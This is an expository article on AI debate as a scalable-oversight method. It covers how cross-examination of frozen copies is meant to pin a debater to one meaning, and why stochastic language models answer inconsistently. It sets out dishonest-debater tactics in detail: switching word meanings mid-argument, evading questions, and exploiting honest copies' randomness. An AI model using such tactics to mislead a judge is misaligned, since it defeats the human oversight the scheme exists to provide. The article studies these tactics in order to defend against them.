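# Cross-Examination and Answer Consistency of Stochastic Language-Model Debaters

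## Debate, cross-examination and what counts as a copy of a language model

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that a person cannot settle alone. Two models argue for their answers in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge picks a winner. Cross-examination is an additional rule that lets one debater question separate copies of the other, which cannot communicate with each other, and quote their answers to the judge. A debater that means different things in different parts of an argument should then visibly contradict itself. However, a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions without having changed its position.

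### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Its aim is more to provide a good training signal than to produce a persuasive transcript. If the game favours truth, a model trained on it for long enough should open with the true answer.

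Whether the game favours truth depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, a claim that the three authors put at the centre of the proposal and treat as an empirical matter. If the claim holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can when both play their best (a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent gains by changing only its own strategy). The proposal still has institutional backing. In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government institute UK AISI, set out the gaps that remain in the method, and the institute based a research agenda on them.

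The running example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that the two debaters think decides the question, not the full list of considerations, so a debate can be short. A debater must therefore keep to their original proposal. If Alice answers Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

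A toy experiment in the same paper measured how much it helps the honest player when the liar must commit to an answer in advance. The judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to it, one on behalf of the true digit and one on behalf of a false one. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to declare its false digit before play began, the honest player won 88.9% of games. It won 74.4% when any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, which in effect let the liar choose its digit last. With four pixels, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of games against a liar with a declared digit and 59.7% against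 one without. In the four-pixel game, letting the liar choose late removed more than two thirds of the improvement debate had made over random pixels. The players were search algorithms and could not lie about a pixel, so these percentages are weak evidence about arguments in prose, where a liar has many more ways to avoid committing to a story.

### How cross-examination arose

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the models. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. For example, one question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The team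 wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

The team first tried free-form debate with statements of up to 350 characters and judges from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They then moved to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour, but the debates still did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or complained that they were too vague. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent understood the question but asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question to take back control of the conversation.

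The judge could not have solved this by reading more closely. Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in 2021 that a listener who hears two physicists each claim to have found a flaw in the other's argument cannot know which flaw to look into. So the team made the format stricter. In each round, the debaters wrote arguments of two to four claims within 250 characters and objected to each other's arguments. Each later round dealt only with one disputed objection from the round before, until the question was narrow enough for the judge to decide.

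That made it harder to change the subject, but the dishonest side could now change the meaning of its words. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, floating in a tub, a debater argued that once the air is out, the iceberg floats lower and displaces more water, which makes the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning made the step under attack true. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but the explanation did not work reliably when it had to fit in 250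 characters and the judge was new to the physics. The judge could not simply penalize vagueness either, because an honest debater with the same 250 characters will also be vague.

Barnes told Filan that her first idea was to have debaters write down in advance every claim they might want to use. She abandoned it as unworkable because the possible lines of attack multiply too quickly, and an opponent will look for a question the list does not cover. Christiano passed the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested asking the question of a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge.

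Under the resulting rule, a debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters. The question goes to a copy of whoever wrote that text, "at the time when they wrote it", and the copy replies in at most 200 characters. The examiner may ask a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show. A statement therefore means whatever its author would have said it meant straight after writing it. The case for cross-examination as a way of forcing commitment depends entirely on a dishonest copy being unable to tell which reading will be convenient later.

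Because human debaters cannot be copied, the team had to improvise substitutes. In one, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the round in question, have the opponent confirm an answer, and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could otherwise backtrack forever. In another, which the team had not tried, each side would have a partner waiting outside the room. The suspected debater's partner would read the record up to the disputed claim and give a new answer, and the accuser's partner would win the debate by distinguishing it from the suspect one.

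Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples. Those examples involved people who knew the spirit of the rules and mostly followed it, so the results don't show how a real copy of a language model would answer.

### What one call to a language model does

A language model is a large, fixed set of numbers, called weights, used to compute how a text is likely to continue. On each call, the model receives a context, which is all the text available to it, including the instructions, the debate so far and the question. From this context it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during this process, and in the simplest setup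 nothing carries over to the next call unless someone puts it into the next context.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives the probability of a whole output as a product over its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $x$ is the context, $\theta$ the weights, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ the tokens of the output $y$ in order. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the context and everything the model has produced before it. Many different outputs amount to the same answer. "Only the ice" and "the frozen part, not the air" differ in every token that matters to the software and in nothing that matters to the judge. If $A(y)$ stands for the answer that an output $y$ contains, the probability of an answer $a$ is the sum over all outputs that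 contain it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,A(y)=a} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

These probabilities, taken over all possible answers to one fixed prompt, make up the model's answer distribution, and the most probable answer is the modal answer. There are far too many possible outputs to sum over in practice, so the usual substitute is to call the model repeatedly and count the answers. Ten answers from ten copies under the 2019 rule are a small sample of this kind.

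Temperature, written $\tau$, controls how random each draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by $\tau$ before converting them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at $\tau = 1$, they have about 84% and 16% at $\tau = 0.5$, and about 60% and 40% at $\tau = 2$. By convention, a temperature of zero means that the software always takes the most likely token, so the same context should give the same output every time.

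The answer a language model gives at temperature zero need not be its most common answer at $\tau = 1$. Suppose a model has four possible opening tokens, each of which settles the rest of the reply. One has a probability of 40% and leads to "only the ice". The other three have 20% each and all lead to "ice and air". At $\tau = 1$ the model replies "ice and air" 60% of the time, but at temperature zero it always gives the minority answer, "only the ice". *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* also treats this kind of consistency as trivial, and warns that always taking the most likely token often produces worse solutions.

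### Asking the same debater again

A human witness who returns to the stand is still the same person, but what "the same debater" means for a language model depends on which of several things the experimenter holds fixed and which they let vary.

A copy of a debater must have the same weights, but sharing weights is far from sufficient. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters, so that neither is stronger than the other. If shared weights were enough, the honest debater would be a copy of the dishonest one, yet the two differ in context: the answer each defends, its instructions and what it has said.

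It matters which messages a copy has in its context. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define a debate with cross-examination as one in which both debaters and the judge can query independent, non-communicating copies of either debater. For language models, they note, it is enough to query the same model with any previous messages in the debate removed from the context, which takes one line of code. This copy differs slightly from the 2019 version, which kept everything up to the moment when the debater wrote the disputed claim. A copy with the entire debate removed has never seen that claim, so the examiner has to quote it, and the copy interprets it more or less as a stranger would, without the surrounding argument that the 2019 version still has.

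The random seed is the number from which the software generates its random draws. With the same weights, context, question and seed, a model should in principle reproduce its output exactly. Fixing the seed is therefore useful for reproducing an answer but of little use for questioning the model, because ten runs with one seed give only one answer. A fixed seed also doesn't preserve a decision across different questions, since changing a word in the question changes the probabilities to which the same random draws are applied. The copies that Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind are independent, which for a sampled model implies fresh randomness for each.

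Private notes are the easiest thing to overlook when copying a debater. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the software often hides it from the opponent and the judge. If a debater decided in its notes that "the iceberg" excludes the air, and the experimenter restores only the public transcript, the copy has to make that decision again and may make it differently. The untested 2019 game with partners addressed this by letting debaters write notes, hidden from the judge, on what they meant. The partner who answered afresh would read those notes up to the relevant point.

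The live debater is the running instance, with the whole debate so far in its context. A frozen copy is the same model restored to an earlier point in the debate, without anything said since. A faithful frozen copy has the live debater's weights, instructions and private notes up to that point, but makes its own random draws. By round five, the live debater's context includes the honest side's attack on the claim about spilling water, so it can infer which reading of the claim would help it. The frozen copy from round two has only the claim and a question about it.

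For the frozen copy's answers to count against the live debater, four assumptions have to hold.

1. The copy follows the live debater's strategy. Identical weights do not guarantee this, since the copy faces a short question where the live debater faces an argument, and training may have rewarded the two situations differently. Irving and colleagues discuss a variant that treats every step of the debate as a separate agent, precisely so that a later one has no motive to defend an earlier one's lie. Cross-examination needs copies that answer as members of the same side.

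2. The copy's answers do not depend on anything said after the point of restoration. Deleting the later messages removes the direct route. But the examiner has read those messages and writes the question with them in mind, so the wording can give away what the dispute has become.

3. Copies of a committed debater agree. For Brown-Cohen and colleagues the intuition behind the rule is that independent copies "must give consistent answers". Barnes and colleagues ask for less in their formal argument: each copy has to give the settled answer with a probability above 50%.

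4. The examiner can foresee the answers or measure them. Barnes and colleagues reason that two debaters who are copies of each other know everything the other knows, down to the distribution of answers where there is no consistent one. Barnes added, in the interview with Filan, that the debaters would share activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. Without that access, a debater that has spent its reasoning on its own case may have no idea what the other side would reply, and has to ask repeatedly and count.

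## How questioning separate copies is meant to bind a debater to one position

Barnes and colleagues argue that questioning frozen copies leaves a dishonest debater with two bad options. If the copies all give an ambiguous term the same meaning, part of the argument fails. If they give it different meanings, the examiner can quote the contradiction to the judge.

### A claim with two meanings

Suppose a dishonest debater wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y. It makes an ambiguous claim, X, and argues that X is true and that X implies Y. The argument fails because X is true only when read as X1, which doesn't imply Y, while the reading that does imply Y, X2, is false.

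As in the iceberg debate, the opponent can interpret X as X1 when the honest debater attacks X, and as X2 when the honest debater attacks the step from X to Y. Either way, the judge sees a defensible reply in the final round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

Barnes and colleagues accept that when X has only two readings, it is enough for the honest debater to ask what X means before choosing where to object. This is not enough when a concept has more readings than anyone can rule out in the amount of text the judge has time to read. At least two readings then remain possible after every clarification, and the opponent can still pick whichever is convenient.

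In cross-examination, the honest debater asks the opponent's frozen copies which sense they meant before choosing what to attack. If they answer X1, it attacks the step to Y, and if they answer X2, it attacks X. If the copies disagree, it quotes the disagreement. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so even a long cross-examination takes very little of the judge's time.

Barnes and colleagues mention two other benefits. A debater can force its opponent to take a stance on a question at any point, and the two sides can build up a set of agreed claims that the judge can treat as true.

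### Counting primes

In the worked example, the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater claims nine, so it has to add a prime somewhere, and it claims five up to 10 when there are only four. The honest debater objects, and the next round is about that objection. The dishonest debater splits the range at 5 and claims two primes "between 5 and 10", which makes five when added to the three primes up to 5.

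The word "between" leaves open whether the upper group includes 5. If the honest debater objects that the upper group has only one prime, the live debater can reply that 5 counts, so there are two. If the objection is that the two groups overlap, the live debater can reply that 5 doesn't count, so they don't.

Before making any objection, the honest debater asks a copy to restate the phrase using the signs for "less than", "greater than" and "equal to". In the branch Barnes and colleagues play out, the copy replies that the numbers are greater than 5 and at most 10. The two groups now fit together without overlapping, but 7 is the only prime in the upper one. The honest debater objects that this group contains one prime, not two, which the judge can check by going through five numbers.

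The copy could instead say that 5 belongs to the upper group, which would then contain two primes, 5 and 7, as claimed. But the debater has also counted 5 among the three primes up to 5, so the two counts no longer add up to the number of primes up to 10. The honest debater accepts the claim about the upper group and objects to the structure of the argument. Moving 5 out of the lower group doesn't help the dishonest side, because only 2 and 3 remain there, making the claim of three primes false. Whether 10 belongs to the upper group doesn't matter, because it isn't prime.

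If some copies include 5 and others exclude it, the honest debater can quote both answers. The only remaining possibility is that the copy refuses to say. No definite answer can support the claim, because the range contains only four primes, and any consistent way of dividing it gives a total of four.

### A computation too large to read

The formal version replaces the counting argument with a computation of $2^n$ steps, which for $n = 30$ is just over a billion. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation ends in state C. If the states were short, the honest debater could find the error by repeated halving. It would ask for the state at the midpoint. Since the start is right and the end is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and the honest debater would challenge that half. Thirty halvings would reduce the billion steps to one, which the judge could check.

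If each state is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can only offer short descriptions, each of which fits many exact states. This does little harm in the first round. Barnes and colleagues reason that exactly one midpoint state follows from the correct start and exactly one leads to C. These two states differ in at least one bit, and the opponent's answer about that bit shows which half to challenge. In the next round, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. A huge number of readings of the middle may fit some reading of the start, and a huge number may fit some reading of the end, while none fits both. Questions about single bits can't narrow the readings enough, because a state of 1,000 bits has $2^{1000}$ possible values and a hundred answers still leave $2^{900}$ of them open.

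Copies taken at the start of the game solve this problem. For every step $k$ and every bit $i$ of the state at that step, such a copy has a distribution of answers it would give if asked for that bit. The debater counts as committed to a value if its copies give that value with a probability $p$ above 50%. Together, these values form a complete state $S_k$ for every step, as definite as if the debater had written out the whole computation in advance. Barnes and colleagues describe $S_k$ as a value the debater has in mind, but their condition depends only on the answer distribution, so a debater whose copies output 1 in 51% of cases is committed to 1, just like one whose copies always do.

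The honest debater can now apply the halving method to the states $S_k$. This sequence begins at the correct start and ends at the wrong C, so at least one step breaks the rules of the computation, and halving finds such a step. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to read them all. If the live debater stands by those bits, the judge sees the illegal step. If it changes one, the honest debater asks fresh copies about that bit until one gives the old value, then quotes that answer.

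A copy contradicts the live debater with probability $p$ and fails to do so with probability $1-p$. All of $n$ independent copies fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of obtaining at least one contradicting quote is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.6$ and five questions, this is $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%.

| Chance that one copy contradicts the live debater | 1 question | 3 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions |
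|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 51% | 51% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

The ten questions that the 2019 rules give as an example are therefore more than enough to find any answer that most copies give. As the top row shows, they also have about a two-in-three chance of finding an answer that one copy in ten gives.

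Barnes and colleagues call the situation with a favoured value "Case 1". Their write-up works out only this case and links to a separate document for the full proof. For a single bit, the only other case is when copies say 0 and 1 equally often, and the same formula applies. Whichever value the live debater adopts, each copy gives the opposite one with probability one half, so ten questions produce at least one contradicting quote 99.9% of the time.

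For the same reason, the honest debater does not need a precise estimate of $p$. It may well mistake a 49% answer for the favoured one, but a 49% answer is almost as easy to obtain and quote. The quote means less near one half, however. At 50%, the copies contradict each other as often as they contradict the live debater, and these contradictions count against the debater only if an honest debater's copies would have agreed.

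### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends what debate can settle from the class of problems PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. The comparison comes from Irving and colleagues, who replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without opposing debaters, such a judge can settle problems in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check directly, such as a completed sudoku.

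Debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With the halving method, for example, thirty rounds of debate are enough to find an error in a computation of a billion steps, if each state fits on a page. Plain debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could search through all possible debates one at a time and work out who wins.

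For a problem in NEXP, a correct "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. Suppose a network has $2^{30}$ points, and a short rule determines which points are linked. The problem is to decide whether every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two linked points have the same colour. A proof of "yes" is a full colouring, which has more than a billion entries. But a judge who could look up any entry would need only two to see that a colouring is wrong, if someone said where to look.

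Frozen copies let the honest debater look up the dishonest debater's answer for each point independently. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a graph has a valid colouring, in which no two linked points share a colour, when none exists. If its copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a colouring, so some pair of linked points must share a colour. The honest debater asks one copy about the first point and another about the second, then quotes both answers. A live debater that had said "red" for the first point would say "blue" for the second, but a copy that hasn't heard the first question can't adjust its answer to fit.

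Complexity theorists had already used separation in this way in multi-prover interactive proofs, where a verifier questions two or more provers and compares their answers. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin, much like two suspects whom police question in separate rooms. It is a classic result that separated provers can establish any correct claim in NEXP. *Affine Relativization*, a paper on the limits of certain proof techniques, gives a streamlined proof of it.

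The provers in those proofs are all on the same side, so nobody tells the verifier where the error is. A colouring with one bad link in a billion would pass almost any random check. The classic proof deals with this by translating the problem into algebra so that one error makes many answers wrong. The translation requires a full description of the verifier's check, which nobody has when the check is a human judgement. Cross-examination doesn't need the translation, because an opponent points to the bad link. But it relies on that opponent playing optimally, which is a demanding condition given that Barnes and colleagues suspect the game has no equilibrium.

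In Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a training method "accesses" a complexity class if a polynomial-time human has a strategy under which an optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly. The human may be unable to check any particular answer. NEXP therefore describes what the judge could trust if training had worked perfectly.

By the end of 2020 the originators, Barnes and Christiano, had become less hopeful. In *Debate update*, they point out that the results for PSPACE and NEXP both assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They had never expected real debaters to have that, but they had hoped that clever ways of representing a problem would make up for the difference. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, where a correct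 "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check quickly using random numbers.

A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. Both claims are unambiguous, so copies of the debater would repeat them consistently. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't tell which to attack without factoring the number. Cross-examination can establish what a debater means, but it doesn't help find an error that neither side can locate.

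### Reading one line of a long calculation

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate question, how much the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The paper's main technique is also called cross-examination, but it involves no copies. One debater, Alice, writes out an entire calculation as a circuit, giving the output of every gate (an elementary logical operation on two bits). The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.

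The verifier reads Bob's pointer to a gate, then that gate's output and its two inputs. This takes $\log_2 m + 3$ bits for a circuit with $m$ gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates. Alice loses the debate if she gets even one gate wrong, but if she has made no mistake, Bob has no error to point to.

The debaters can then apply the same method to the verifier's own reasoning. If the verifier would need a long calculation over the transcript to decide a debate, Alice writes out that calculation too, Bob points to a faulty gate in it, and the verifier again reads one location. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems decidable with a number of queries proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the verifier a fixed advice string for each input length.

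They say an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for any problem that depends on every bit of the input, and the upper bound depends on the size of the original verifier's calculation. If that calculation had $n^2$ gates, the formula gives about 43 queries. That is still far fewer than a million, and it is a stronger result than anything Barnes and colleagues proved about the judge's workload.

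It covers fewer problems than the claim about NEXP, because Alice has to write out her full calculation, and a billion-entry colouring would never fit in a transcript of reasonable length. The proof also assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and that they are deterministic, meaning they always make the same move in the same situation. The paper shows that letting the verifier make random choices saves it almost nothing. According to the paper, it isn't clear how to define randomised debaters so that their debates would still be convincing. It lists as an open problem whether debates between actual language models would scale the same way.

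### Evasive copies and honest ones

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their argument, which is that a copy might evade questions by saying nothing specific enough to expose a flaw in the debater's argument or contradict another copy. They answer that a debater can't reach a conclusion without making specific claims. If the honest debater asks "do you agree that C is true?" and the copy replies that the question is badly framed, the honest debater can quote that reply whenever the opponent tries to use C. Barnes and colleagues still think some dishonest strategy might break the mechanism, and they expect it to combine evasion and inconsistency.

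Even partial evasion makes contradictions considerably harder to find. Suppose copies dodge a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and split their remaining answers evenly. Whichever answer the live debater gives, only one copy in ten contradicts it, so ten questions produce a contradicting quote 65% of the time, compared with 99.9% if the copies never dodged. The honest debater can ask more often or quote the dodges.

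An evasive answer is harder to judge than a contradiction. In the iceberg debate, the examiner asks whether "displacement" means the submerged volume of the ice and air together or of the ice alone. The write-up lists other possible meanings, including the displacement caused by the ice's weight, and gives two meanings for "weight" itself, so an honest debater might answer "neither". The suggested remedy is to rephrase the question to meet the objection and, if the copy still won't answer, to show the judge the exchange as evidence of bad faith. This works only if the judge can tell a fair complaint from a tactical one in a subject the judge doesn't know well.

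The argument allows for much randomness in a dishonest debater's answers but none in an honest debater's. Dishonest copies can waver almost evenly between two values, and the honest debater still gets its quote. Under the rules, the judge should assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, and a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it lied. The examiner may also ask a question ten times and show the answer it likes best, so if an honest copy sometimes misspeaks, a dishonest examiner can collect its mistakes at the rate given by the same formula. One reader raised a related worry about the version of the game with human partners, that an opponent could ask something so abstruse and irrelevant that two honest partners would probably answer it differently.

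The formal theory of debate gave researchers little reason to consider honest debaters whose answers vary at random. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted that the original debate framework assumes an honest strategy that can simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps. A debater using this strategy computes the correct value of a bit and gives it every time.

A debater's copies can contradict each other even if none of them makes an error, as the colouring example shows. Suppose a valid colouring exists and the honest debater says so. Swapping red and blue everywhere gives another valid colouring, so there are always several, and the debater's copies must all use the same one without communicating. A debater with unlimited computing power could follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the valid colouring that comes first in alphabetical order. A language model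 that works out a new solution on each call could be right that the network is colourable, describe a valid colouring every time, and still have two copies say "red" for two linked points.

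## Why one model gives different answers to the same question

Language models also contradict themselves for more mundane reasons than finding two different valid colourings. Some of these reasons apply even when the prompts are identical. Others require a change in wording or context, and cross-examination changes both.

### Sampling and fresh reasoning

Random token sampling alone produces a good deal of disagreement. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) collected 16 answers to each of 1,000 reasoning questions under identical settings. All 16 agreed on 457 of the questions. On 201, the most common answer led the runner-up by six votes or fewer, and on 90 of those by two or fewer. The study then collected 16 more answers to each of the 201 close questions, and the most common answer changed on 33 of them. An examiner who asks ten copies can easily find a majority that a larger sample would reverse.

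Test scores tend to hide this kind of disagreement. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Here $A$ is the score for one answer, $x$ is the question and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in answering it. The first term is large when some questions are harder than others, and the second is large when the model gives different answers to the same question. Suppose two models each score 50% on a set of yes-or-no questions. One is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest, so its copies never disagree. The other is right half the time on every question, so two of its copies disagree half the time. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions,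 the noise from re-answering usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions, and on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it was typically more than twice as large.

A steady overall score is weak evidence that copies of a model agree on individual questions. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested models on a method for managing software projects, reports standard deviations between runs of only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. But if a model had a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right in an exam of 1,000, and always answered the rest the same way, its score would still have a standard deviation of half a point. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), two models were tested over six passes, most of which used different examples in the prompt. They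 changed their answer at least once on 29% and 32% of the items, yet the changes largely cancelled out in the score.

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each copy of a model writes its own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain isn't enough to understand such a model. They keep the reasoning up to a chosen point and sample many continuations from there, which is the same as restoring a frozen copy together with its private notes.

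*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines a 67,117-character reasoning chain that OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, produced for a geometry problem. The researchers restarted the model from the line breaks in this chain, sampled 16 continuations from each, and counted how many reached the correct answer. In roughly the first quarter of the chain, the model repeatedly set up a calculation, made a mistake and corrected it, and the success rate swung between 62% and 100%. The rate later settled at 100%, and the model's remaining uncertainty about individual tokens was only over interchangeable wording. *Forking Fast* (2026) also finds that the probabilities of the possible outcomes change smoothly over most of a text and shift at a small number of forking points.

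If a copy is restored after the debater has settled on a meaning, with its private notes intact, it would almost always give the same answer, while a copy without the notes may choose differently wherever more than one continuation is plausible. Restoring the notes therefore makes an honest debater's copies more consistent, and it also makes a dishonest debater's copies more likely to repeat whichever meaning the debater had settled on in its notes.

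It is less clear whether longer reasoning makes answers more stable. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran three reasoning models ten times at each of several effort settings. Higher effort produced more tokens, but not reliably better answers or less variation between runs. Turning reasoning on may still help. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made moral judgements about people from different demographic groups substantially more consistent in three of the models and less consistent in none.

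Models also differ a great deal in how much their answers vary. *CogGym* (2026) measured the spread of repeated answers at temperature 1 and compared it with the spread among human participants. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. The human spread is between different people, so these figures don't show that Claude Opus is more consistent than one person asked repeatedly. In *DecoyCount* (2026), which asked models to count objects in images, Kimi K3's counts varied most in every condition, and GPT-6 Astra's varied least.

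Open-ended questions leave more room for variation than questions with fixed choices. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models identify the main themes in a collection of customer comments. With 100 comments, more than half of Claude Fable 5's themes, by weight, changed on average between two identical runs. With 5,000 comments, nearly three quarters did. The themes that appeared in both of its runs kept their order. GPT-5.6 Sol was less stable than Claude Fable 5 in the main comparison. Asking a frozen copy "What did you mean by that?" is more like this task than asking it whether 5 belongs to the upper group.

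### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Identical prompts often produce different answers even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ equals 0 in ordinary computer arithmetic, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ equals 0.1.

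Such errors usually make no difference to the text, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the runs had picked different tokens, the model was continuing a different text in each.

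Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero on twelve hardware setups, varying the type and number of processors and how many questions the system handled at once. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve setups on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. BF16 and FP16 store each number in 16 bits, and FP32 uses 32. BF16 is less precise than FP16.

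| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60% | 6.00% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92% | 1.30% | 0% |

The reasoning models varied most, because they write much longer outputs and their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied. However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. On MATH500, the accuracy of the first model in the table varied by only about one percentage point in BF16.

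Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order of additions between identical calls to changes in the number of other people using the service. A server processes requests in batches, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The number of other users therefore affects the rounding, which is how two runs can differ, though the other users' text doesn't enter the answer. Another common explanation is that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab found this inadequate, because the same multiplication on the same processor gives identical results a thousand times in a row.

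Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

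Many differences between answers at temperature zero are harmless. A judge would see no contradiction, for example, between "Queens" and "New York City". In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times and measured separately how often the text and the answer stayed the same. On a logic task, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time to 99.6% of the questions, but the same text to only 36.8%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time to only half of the questions. These models are now old, and the researchers warned that their method of extracting answers was partly hard-coded. When they ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic.

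Rounding can also decide the verdict when the arguments are evenly balanced. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew questions from 500 US appeal cases in which one judge had dissented. They gave models the facts and each party's strongest arguments, then asked 20 times at temperature zero who should win. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdict varied on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's on 50.4%. The verdict of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that always ran at temperature 1, varied on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

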